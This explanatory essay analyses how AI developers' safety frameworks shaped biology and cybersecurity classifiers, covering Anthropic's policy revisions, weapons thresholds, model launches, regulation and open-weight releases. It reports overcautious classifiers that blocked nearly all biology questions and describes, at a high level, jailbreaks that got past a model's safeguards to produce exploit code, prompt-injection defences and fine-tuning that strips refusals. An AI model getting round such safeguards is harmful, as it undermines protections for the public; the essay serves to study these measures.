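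Anthropic also doubted that any company could meet the higher safety levels alone. It cited the research organisation RAND, which had judged that protection against the most capable state hackers was "currently not possible". Anthropic said it could have defined the later levels to be easy to meet, but that doing so would have undermined the policy's purpose.

The argument is stronger for commitments to pause than for commitments to use classifiers. A unilateral pause might well leave the world no safer if competitors kept going, and FAR.AI's comparison of jailbreak costs had shown how easily an attacker could switch to a less protected model. But a company does not need its competitors' cooperation to run a classifier on its own product. Anthropic had been doing so for nine months when it rewrote the policy.

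The clearest loss was the pledge to pause. Version 2.2, the policy in force when Anthropic launched Claude Opus 4, allowed Anthropic to deploy a model past the weapons threshold only with the ASL-3 safeguards in place. In version 3.4, Anthropic promises to delay development and deployment if it has, or will soon have, a model that can automate AI research and there is clear evidence that no competitor is close to building one. It also makes commitments for cases where it can be confident that other developers are following its industry recommendations.

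In other circumstances, Anthropic says it would "strongly consider" pausing. In April, it amended the policy to clarify that it could pause whenever it thought this appropriate, which gives customers and competitors no assurance about what it will do. The policy also requires Anthropic's board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust to explicitly approve any report in which the company justifies a decision largely by pointing to the risks that other developers already impose.

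Anthropic replaced some of the old requirements with a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of goals that it grades itself against. One goal was to develop red-teaming that outperformed the hundreds of participants in its bug bounty, and Anthropic pursued this goal with the automated system it described in October. Anthropic calls the goals nonbinding but says it will try not to weaken a goal simply because it has failed to reach it.

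It also promised a Risk Report every three to six months, explaining how its models' capabilities, the likely threats and the safeguards relate to one another. Each report must describe notable cases where the company's safeguards differed from its earlier description of them. The May 2025 safeguards report had made the case for a single release. Regular reports make it easier for outsiders to notice when a safeguard weakens or a confident prediction turns out wrong.

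Outside review of these reports covers the substance of Anthropic's reasoning, unlike the procedural reviews in the earlier policy. Anthropic must commission a review only if a report covers a model that can automate AI research and Anthropic withholds information that a safety researcher would need to judge the report's conclusion. A model's ability to help with biological weapons does not trigger a review, no matter how much evidence Anthropic withholds. Anthropic amended the policy in April 2026 to let the Trust request a review in other cases.

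### The duty to keep biological classifiers

For biological weapons, the new policy is more specific about classifiers than the old one. In October 2024, Anthropic moved classifiers from the binding text to a separate, nonbinding plan for ASL-3. In version 3.4, it says it will maintain or improve its ASL-3 protections, including "classifier guards at least as robust as our initial Constitutional Classifiers". The protections also include red-teaming, bounties, threat intelligence and controls on who is exempt from the classifiers.

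This promise is firmer than a roadmap goal but less firm than it looks, because, according to a footnote, the company's plans in this part of the policy only summarise commitments made elsewhere. In the main rules on Risk Reports, Anthropic commits either to keep its safeguards in line with its published description or to track and report noteworthy changes. It also says it should make a "strong attempt" to prevent lasting changes from significantly increasing the risk. Anthropic could therefore argue that the policy lets it replace its classifiers if it explains the change and believes the replacement is good enough.

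The standard of robustness is also hard to apply. Anthropic gives no figure for it and does not say which of its early classifiers it means, and these differed in size and strictness. Attackers have improved since then, so an automated system built in 2026 could break a classifier much sooner, even one that performs as well as before on the attacks of 2025.

### Two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons

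The policy now has two weapons thresholds, which Anthropic's system cards call CB-1 and CB-2. They cover chemical and biological weapons but not nuclear and radiological weapons, which the original threshold included.

| | CB-1: known weapons | CB-2: novel weapons |
|---|---|---|
| Whom the model helps | People with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree | A team with millions of dollars and recent PhDs from leading programmes |
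| What it does for them | Significantly helps them obtain or make a potentially catastrophic weapon and deploy it | Replaces a specialist, one of perhaps a few hundred in the world, whom they would otherwise have to recruit |
| What Anthropic plans to do | Maintain or improve the ASL-3 protections | Apply protections at least as strong to a wider range of uses, and advise policymakers on early detection and response |
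| What it recommends for the industry | A strong argument that individuals and small teams will not become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe | The same argument for well-resourced attackers, which would require stronger safeguards and security |

CB-1 keeps the substance of the threshold that led to the 2025 activation. CB-2 concerns weapons that could cause an event at least as bad as COVID-19. Anthropic revised the CB-2 definition on 26 May 2026, saying the new wording better matched the threat it was concerned about. Two weeks later it released Claude Mythos 5, the first model for which meeting the definition was a close call.

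In the system card for Mythos 5, Anthropic treated the model as having reached CB-1 but judged that it had not reached CB-2. It called the second decision "a much less clear judgment than for previous models" and thought that, without safeguards, Mythos 5 could significantly help well-resourced attackers. The CB-1 decision was also partly a precaution. According to *Behold Mythos!*, an article on the release, Anthropic found it "difficult to say" whether people with undergraduate-level technical knowledge could use the model to develop chemical or biological weapons.

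By September, Anthropic used firmer language, judging in the Mythos 5.1 system card that the model had CB-1 capabilities. Its uncertainty was now mostly about the higher threshold, CB-2, which it judged the model had not reached, again with some doubt.

Anthropic based that judgement on expert red-teaming, automated tests and an exercise that paired biologists with AI experts to see whether the model could match human specialists. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* also reports that Mythos 5.1 designed proteins for 12 biological targets and that nearly half of the designs bound to their targets in laboratory tests. The usual rate is 10–15%. The result shows that the model could already do some work that normally requires scarce expertise, but not that it could design a weapon, since designing proteins that bind well is an early step in making many medicines.

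In an outside review, MCNAIR noted that the CB-2 judgement depended heavily on evaluations that require a lot of human work. As far as the reviewers knew, Anthropic had introduced its newest automated test for CB-2 in May, before it released Mythos 5. Testing whether a model can replace a human specialist may require human specialists, but such studies are slow to run and hard to repeat for each new model. This difficulty had already made the laboratory trial out of date.

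### One model with two sets of safeguards

Anthropic released Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026, which are the same underlying model with different safeguards. It made Fable 5 generally available and restricted Mythos 5 to a small number of trusted organisations, initially for defensive cybersecurity.

Fable 5 launched with almost all biology questions blocked. When a classifier flagged a request, the system passed it to a less capable Claude model instead of refusing. Anthropic knew this would frustrate people with legitimate questions, but said that waiting for a more precise classifier would have delayed the release by weeks or months. It had set its classifiers' thresholds to keep false positives low in early 2025, but now accepted a very high rate of them in biology so that it could sell the model for everything else.

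Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher who had joined Anthropic the month before, called the safeguards "a little too trigger-happy for launch", according to Fortune (2026). Anthropic then rewrote the classifier's constitution to describe harmless uses in more detail, consulted experts and retrained the classifier. In August, it reported that the new version sent about 85% fewer biology requests to the weaker model. It said it had checked that the classifier still generally caught harmful and dual-use requests. However, it published no recall figure with the announcement, so outsiders could not tell whether the change had made the safeguards easier to get past.

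The remaining restrictions, on professional biology research, cover much more than help for novices with known weapons. Help with such research is more likely to benefit a well-funded team than a beginner. Anthropic's policy prescribes this wider coverage for CB-2. The company appears to have applied much of the higher standard before deciding that any model had reached CB-2, as it had done with ASL-3 in 2025.

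### The suspension of Fable 5 and the extension to cybersecurity

Three days after the launch, Anthropic withdrew both models because of a dispute about their safeguards against hacking. The US government had issued an export control directive that barred foreign nationals, including Anthropic's employees, from using the models. *Fable's Return and Fallout* attributes the directive to the Commerce Department. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality as they logged in, so it suspended access for everyone.

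Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* says the letter gave no details of the government's concern. The company's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says the directive followed a report by Amazon researchers who had got past Fable 5's safeguards. They had prompted the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the vulnerability. Anthropic tested other models and found that all of them, including its small Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same demonstration.

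Anthropic objected that a narrow jailbreak did not justify recalling a product used by hundreds of millions of people. Testers had spent thousands of hours attacking the safeguards without finding a universal jailbreak, and the company had said at launch that perfect resistance was probably impossible. Anthropic still trained a new classifier. It said the classifier blocked the reported technique in over 99% of cases but also flagged more harmless coding requests. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Anthropic restored access to Fable 5 the next day.

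The public account of the dispute comes mostly from Anthropic, but it shows a practical difficulty with the company's own standard. Anthropic's case for its safeguards had always allowed for occasional failures, while the government had never agreed on how serious a failure had to be before it would intervene. Anthropic began drafting a common scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. The scale would score a jailbreak on how far it takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many tasks it works for, how easily someone could turn it into an attack, and how easy it is to obtain. Anthropic's bounties had mainly judged jailbreaks by how many questions they got answered and in how much detail. The proposed scale also applies the idea of uplift to jailbreaks, so one that reveals only what weaker models already provide would score low.

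By now, developers were using similar safeguards for cybersecurity and biology, as OpenAI did with GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra. Anthropic used classifiers to redirect dangerous hacking requests and placed fewer restrictions on vetted security teams. Dangerous requests are difficult to separate from legitimate ones because defenders look for the same weaknesses as attackers. With Fable 5.1 in September, Anthropic began allowing all users to search for vulnerabilities but continued to redirect requests to write exploits. It expected users of its coding tool to see about 60% fewer interruptions per session.

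For biologists, Anthropic developed a Life Sciences Verification Program with the US government. The program had enrolled its first participants by September, and by mid-November life sciences researchers could apply, according to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*. Mythos 5.2 and the generally available Fable 5.2 were again the same model. On a set of scientific research tasks, Mythos scored 75.3% and Fable 74.6%, and Anthropic attributed the gap to interventions by Fable's safeguards. The restrictions therefore reduced performance only slightly on those tasks, even though they exclude whole areas of professional biology.

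Passing a request to a weaker model protects people only while that model remains much weaker. Anthropic had been sending Fable's biology research requests to its Opus models. In Anthropic's November results, Claude Opus 5.5 scored 82.6% on a protein design test with its safeguards off, compared with 79.1% for Mythos 5.1 and 85.1% for Mythos 5.2. The test does not measure the ability to make weapons. But if Anthropic sends these requests to a model as capable as Opus 5.5, protection will depend much more on that model's safeguards.

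## How far the commitments caused the deployment

Anthropic wrote in its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) that the policy "did incentivize us to develop stronger safeguards", and gave input and output classifiers as its example. It also credited the policy with encouraging OpenAI and Google DeepMind to adopt similar frameworks, and noted that some other companies had since added classifiers against biological weapons.

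A company has a reason to say that its policy worked, although Anthropic admitted in the same announcement that some of its other hopes for the policy had failed. Statements made before the outcome was known are more reliable. Sharma and colleagues linked the classifiers to the policy's commitments in early 2025. In its safeguards report that May, Anthropic listed real-time classifiers first among the measures it was taking "in order to meet the standard". These statements are good evidence of why Anthropic's staff thought they were building classifiers, but they do not show what the company would have done without the policy.

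### Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4

The closest thing to a controlled comparison is Anthropic's May 2025 launch, when it released two models on the same day and applied ASL-3 to only one. Anthropic faced the same reputational and legal pressures with both models. If those pressures alone had led it to deploy the biology classifiers, it would have had reason to put them on both.

Anthropic used some detectors that no capability threshold required. Under the ASL-2 standard, it had to train Sonnet 4 to refuse harmful requests and run automated detection of misuse. According to the system card, Anthropic also gave Sonnet 4 and Opus 4 detectors that could halt them when they met a prompt injection, an instruction hidden in a web page or other material to hijack the model. With these and other defences, Sonnet 4 resisted 86% of such attacks, up from 69%, and Opus 4 resisted 89%, up from 71%.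 Further measures against malicious coding brought both models' safety scores close to 100%.

Sonnet 4 lacked the real-time classifiers for weapons. The system card reports results for Opus 4 with and without the ASL-3 safeguards, but gives only one set for Sonnet 4. When Sonnet 4.5 came out in September 2025, Anthropic's *Understanding Sonnet 4.5's API Safety Filters* described its classifiers as part of "new" protections. If the classifiers interrupted a conversation, the user could continue it with Sonnet 4, which Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Sonnet 4.5* described as posing a lower weapons risk.

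Price could also explain why Opus 4 had classifiers and Sonnet 4 did not, but Sonnet 4.5 is evidence against this. Opus 4 cost customers five times as much per token as Sonnet 4, so Anthropic could more easily absorb the cost of running classifiers on it. Sonnet 4.5 had classifiers even though it cost the same as Sonnet 4, and Anthropic's assessment of the model's capability had changed. The classifiers had also improved, with half as many false positives as in May, so comparing the two Sonnet models does not completely isolate the effect of capability.

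Later releases mostly fit the same pattern. *Introducing Claude Haiku 4.5* says Anthropic released the model under ASL-2 because it posed only limited weapons risks. Haiku was also Anthropic's cheapest line, so cost could explain this decision equally well. In 2026, Anthropic gave Sonnet 5.5 the same chemical and biological protections as Opus 5 and treated it as having reached CB-1.

Another weakness of the comparison is that Anthropic had chosen the model before it had the results. Anthropic's *Activating ASL-3 Protections* describes this as a proactive decision. The test results justified keeping that plan but did not prompt it. If the policy caused the deployment, it did so because Anthropic expected to reach a threshold, not because it had found that a model was over one.

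Second, the case for leaving Sonnet 4 at ASL-2 was less clear than Anthropic suggested when it wrote that the model "did not approach the ASL-3 thresholds of concern". Sonnet 4's scores on the two long virology tasks were too high to rule out the ASL-3 capability and fell in a middle range that called for further evaluation. Anthropic relied on Deloitte's red-teamers, who found Sonnet 4 clearly weaker than Opus 4, and on the planning trial, where it gave less uplift. However, the trial used an earlier and probably less capable version of Sonnet 4. A stricter reading of the policy could have required classifiers for both models.

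### Pressures other than the policy

OpenAI ran a biology monitor on o3 and o4-mini before it treated any model as High capability, which shows that a company did not need to cross its own threshold to deploy a classifier. OpenAI might have wanted the monitor even without its framework. But like Anthropic, it said it was preparing for more capable models. If that was the reason, the threshold influenced OpenAI months before the company applied it.

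The companies also had a great deal of control over their own rules. Anthropic could treat a model as if it had reached ASL-3 without determining that it had. This made no difference to users, since the same classifiers blocked the same requests, but it allowed Anthropic to remove the protections if it later decided that the model was below the threshold.

A promise that a company can interpret and amend restrains it only if breaking or changing the promise has serious consequences, and sometimes the consequences were minor. Fortune's *Google Gemini 2.5 Pro missing model card* (2025) reported that Google had released its newest model without the safety documentation it had promised governments, and that OpenAI had published the system card for its deep research tool weeks late. Both lapses happened in the months before the first activations. Since companies missed deadlines for documents,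 a written commitment alone does not explain why they met a harder deadline for a working safeguard.

Reputation and fear of lawsuits probably contributed. A company whose chatbot helped someone make a biological weapon would face public outrage and legal claims whether or not it had published a framework. These pressures help explain why companies wanted protection against biological misuse, but they explain less well why Anthropic chose not to use the classifiers on Sonnet 4. Falling costs explain even less about the timing, because Anthropic achieved its largest savings after May 2025. They better explain why it kept the classifiers and extended them to other models.

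### Google DeepMind and xAI

Google DeepMind reached a similar decision ten weeks after Anthropic. Its *Gemini 2.5 Deep Think Model Card*, published on 1 August 2025, describes a model that considers several possible solutions in parallel. The company judged that the model knew enough about some stages of making weapons to reach an alert threshold, which is set below the critical level. It could not yet say whether the model had reached the critical level, at which a model would significantly help a poorly resourced attacker to cause mass casualties.

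Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework Version 2.0* required the company to respond to an alert by assessing how close the model was to the critical level and analysing the risk, but it did not prescribe a classifier. The company added safeguards as a precaution, describing them as interventions in the model and the surrounding system to prevent dangerous answers. It also monitored use, restricted abusive accounts and tested the safeguards against jailbreaks. It concluded from an internal safety case that these measures addressed the risk, so outsiders had less to examine than they did for Claude Opus 4 or ChatGPT agent.

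Three companies with separately written frameworks made precautionary decisions within ten weeks. This fits the idea that the frameworks set the timing, but the three decisions were not independent. The companies were releasing models of similar ability at about the same time, used some of the same biology tests, and could read one another's reports. After Anthropic announced that it could not rule out the danger, its competitors would have found it harder to release comparable models without comment.

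Google DeepMind kept its weapons safeguards even after the reason for introducing them no longer applied. According to its *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025), further analysis established that Deep Think had not reached the critical level. The company had also revised its framework in September to give more weight to the additional real-world harm a model could be expected to cause, and less to capability in isolation. Gemini 3 Pro performed significantly better than Deep Think on a benchmark of laboratory research skills, but under the new method it did not reach even the alert threshold.

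The revision may have been an improvement, because a high score on a biology test proves little. It also shows that a developer can change whether a model sets off an alert without making the model less capable. By November, Google DeepMind was keeping its safeguards in place for some reason other than the alert.

xAI took a different approach. Its model card for Grok 4, published in August 2025, describes filters that reject requests for help with biological and chemical weapons. The company's risk framework of the same month set a limit on how often its models could answer restricted requests, fewer than one in 20, and did not make stronger safeguards depend on a new level of capability. xAI therefore had biology filters without an if-then commitment like Anthropic's. However, it introduced them after Anthropic and OpenAI had done so, and may have been following their example.

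xAI's limit is easy to check but depends heavily on the requests in the test. xAI's *Grok 4 Fast Model Card* (2025) gives an answer rate of 0.00 for harmful requests, and the same when users added a jailbreak. The worst result in these refusal tests was 0.01, for the version that answers without reasoning first, when the jailbreak was in the system's instructions. FAR.AI's cheap attack on Grok 4.5 the following year suggests how little such a score may reveal about new attacks, although that was a different model.

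### Models that anyone can download

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google run their models and classifiers on computers they control, so users cannot switch the classifiers off. When a developer releases a model's weights, anyone with suitable hardware can run the model outside the developer's system. The developer can supply a classifier with the weights, but a user who wants dangerous answers can leave it out. The same is true of a probe that monitors the model's internal activity, because the user controls the software that would act on its warning.

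Releasing the weights also removes most of the protections that support a classifier. The developer cannot see users' conversations, ban an attacker, patch a new jailbreak or withdraw copies that people have already downloaded. Refusal training comes with the weights, but a user can remove it as cheaply as someone who stole them could.

Meta, which released its Llama models for download, offered a classifier called Llama Guard that businesses could run with them. Llama Guard can protect the customers of a business that uses it, but it can't protect the public from someone who has downloaded Llama to do harm. In its *Frontier AI Framework*, published in February 2025, Meta said that if it judged a model to be high risk, it would not release the model and would restrict access to a small research team until it had reduced the risk. If it judged the risk critical, it would stop development.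 Meta's if-then commitment could therefore lead it to withhold a model's weights, whereas Anthropic's led to a classifier.

The Chinese company DeepSeek used a separate filter without having made a capability-threshold commitment. In its 2025 *Nature* paper on its R1 model, DeepSeek described a system for its own hosted service that looked for risky keywords and then had a language model review the conversation. It recommended that others who hosted R1 add something similar. This suggests that using a second model to check conversations with the first was a familiar way to moderate a hosted service. However, the system covered harmful content in general, so it is not evidence that DeepSeek would have built a specialised defence against biological weapons.

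OpenAI had to apply its framework to downloadable weights when it released gpt-oss-120b and a smaller companion model on 5 August 2025. It could not rely on the monitors it had built for ChatGPT agent, so it argued that the model was not capable enough to need them. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025) describes how Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI tested this by imitating an attacker with considerable technical skill. They trained the larger model to stop refusing, then used reinforcement learning to improve its performance on biology tasks with access to a web browser. They called this malicious fine-tuning.

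Even after this fine-tuning, the model performed worse than o3, which OpenAI had placed below High capability. It was slightly better at biology than other downloadable models, but Wallace and colleagues judged that releasing it would not substantially advance what such models could do. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group concluded that the fine-tuned model had not reached the High threshold.

OpenAI's test measured what an attacker might create from the model's weights. This was more demanding than counting how often the released model refused dangerous questions, and more important when the developer can't take the weights back. But OpenAI could test only the training methods and tools available in 2025, and people will be able to modify the model with better ones for as long as copies exist.

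The choice of o3 as a yardstick also became less reassuring two days later, when OpenAI took the precaution of treating GPT-5's reasoning model as High capability, although SecureBio had found it about as capable in biology as o3. The decisions were compatible, because the fine-tuned gpt-oss was weaker than both models. But if a model at o3's level now called for caution, OpenAI needed to show that gpt-oss was far enough below that level, not just below it.

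OpenAI applied one framework to two releases in the same week and used classifiers for only one of them. The framework required OpenAI to show that each release was acceptably safe, but OpenAI could use classifiers as part of that argument only for the model it hosted.

### What the laws require

Anthropic observed in 2026 that governments had begun to require frameworks like its own, and named the EU's Code of Practice, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act. None of these requires a developer to use classifiers.

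The EU code comes closest to requiring classifiers. The EU published it in July 2025 as a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply with the AI Act, whose duties for general-purpose models began to apply that August. Developers that sign its safety chapter must assess severe risks, including those from chemical and biological weapons, and adopt suitable safeguards that withstand attempts to defeat them. The code lists filtering a model's inputs and outputs among its examples, along with removing dangerous material from training data and training the model to refuse. A signatory could choose a different combination if it met the standard.

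SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. The framework must explain how they decide whether a model has a capability that could pose a catastrophic risk, what they do to reduce the risk, and how they judge whether those measures are adequate. A developer that significantly changes its framework must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days. The state can seek up to $1 million for each violation. The RAISE Act, due to take effect in January 2027, requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents within 72 hours.

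Under the California law, a developer that promised classifiers in its legally required framework would have to run them until it changed the framework. The law could therefore bind a company to a safeguard the company chose, even though the law doesn't prescribe one. But Anthropic says it meets the new requirements through public documents other than its Responsible Scaling Policy, including a separate Frontier Compliance Framework, so a state may not be able to enforce a promise about classifiers made in the policy.

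No law or code required Anthropic to protect Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. OpenAI launched ChatGPT agent a week after the EU published its code and about two weeks before the AI Act's duties applied. Drafts of the code had circulated since 2024, so both companies could see these rules coming and may have wanted to be ready. Expecting the rules might have encouraged them to document their safeguards, but it does not easily explain why Anthropic treated two models differently on the same day.

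### Timing, method and justification

The strongest evidence is that the commitments affected when companies deployed classifiers. Anthropic and OpenAI prepared biology classifiers as their models approached the thresholds, and Google DeepMind added safeguards once a model reached its warning level. Anthropic's decisions about Sonnet 4 and Sonnet 4.5 are particularly useful evidence because the two models had the same price but different assessments. The frameworks made the companies prepare for a danger they expected within months, but did not set the date or specify exactly which model needed protection.

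The commitments had less influence on the choice of method. Anthropic's 2023 policy stated that classifiers or similar technologies should be deployed at ASL-3, and the company removed that sentence only about three months before it published its classifier research. The original wording may have influenced the researchers, although it no longer bound Anthropic by the time of the launch. After the removal, the policy favoured classifiers mainly by requiring evidence of robustness that refusal training had not provided. The practices of xAI and DeepSeek suggest that hosted services would have used some kind of filter anyway. Without the commitments, Anthropic might have settled for a cheaper filter, with less red-teaming and no published argument that it was good enough.

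A more sceptical explanation is that the companies wanted these safeguards for commercial and legal reasons and used their frameworks to present the decision as principled. This is hard to rule out because the companies had freedom to interpret the rules. It fits Google DeepMind in November 2025 quite well, since the company kept its safeguards after its framework had stopped giving it a specific reason to. Anthropic's actions in early 2025 are harder to explain this way, because it had spent months developing and attacking classifiers for a standard that none of its released models yet had to meet, and then accepted extra computation and false positives on its most capable product.

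Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI described delaying a launch in 2025 because its classifiers were not ready, which would have been stronger evidence that the commitments constrained them. The nearest case is from 2026, when Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 with almost all biology questions blocked rather than wait for a more precise classifier. Anthropic was willing to make the product much less useful to biologists, but not to release it without the safeguard. By then it had been running classifiers for a year, so habit and fear of a public failure could have influenced that decision as much as the policy did.
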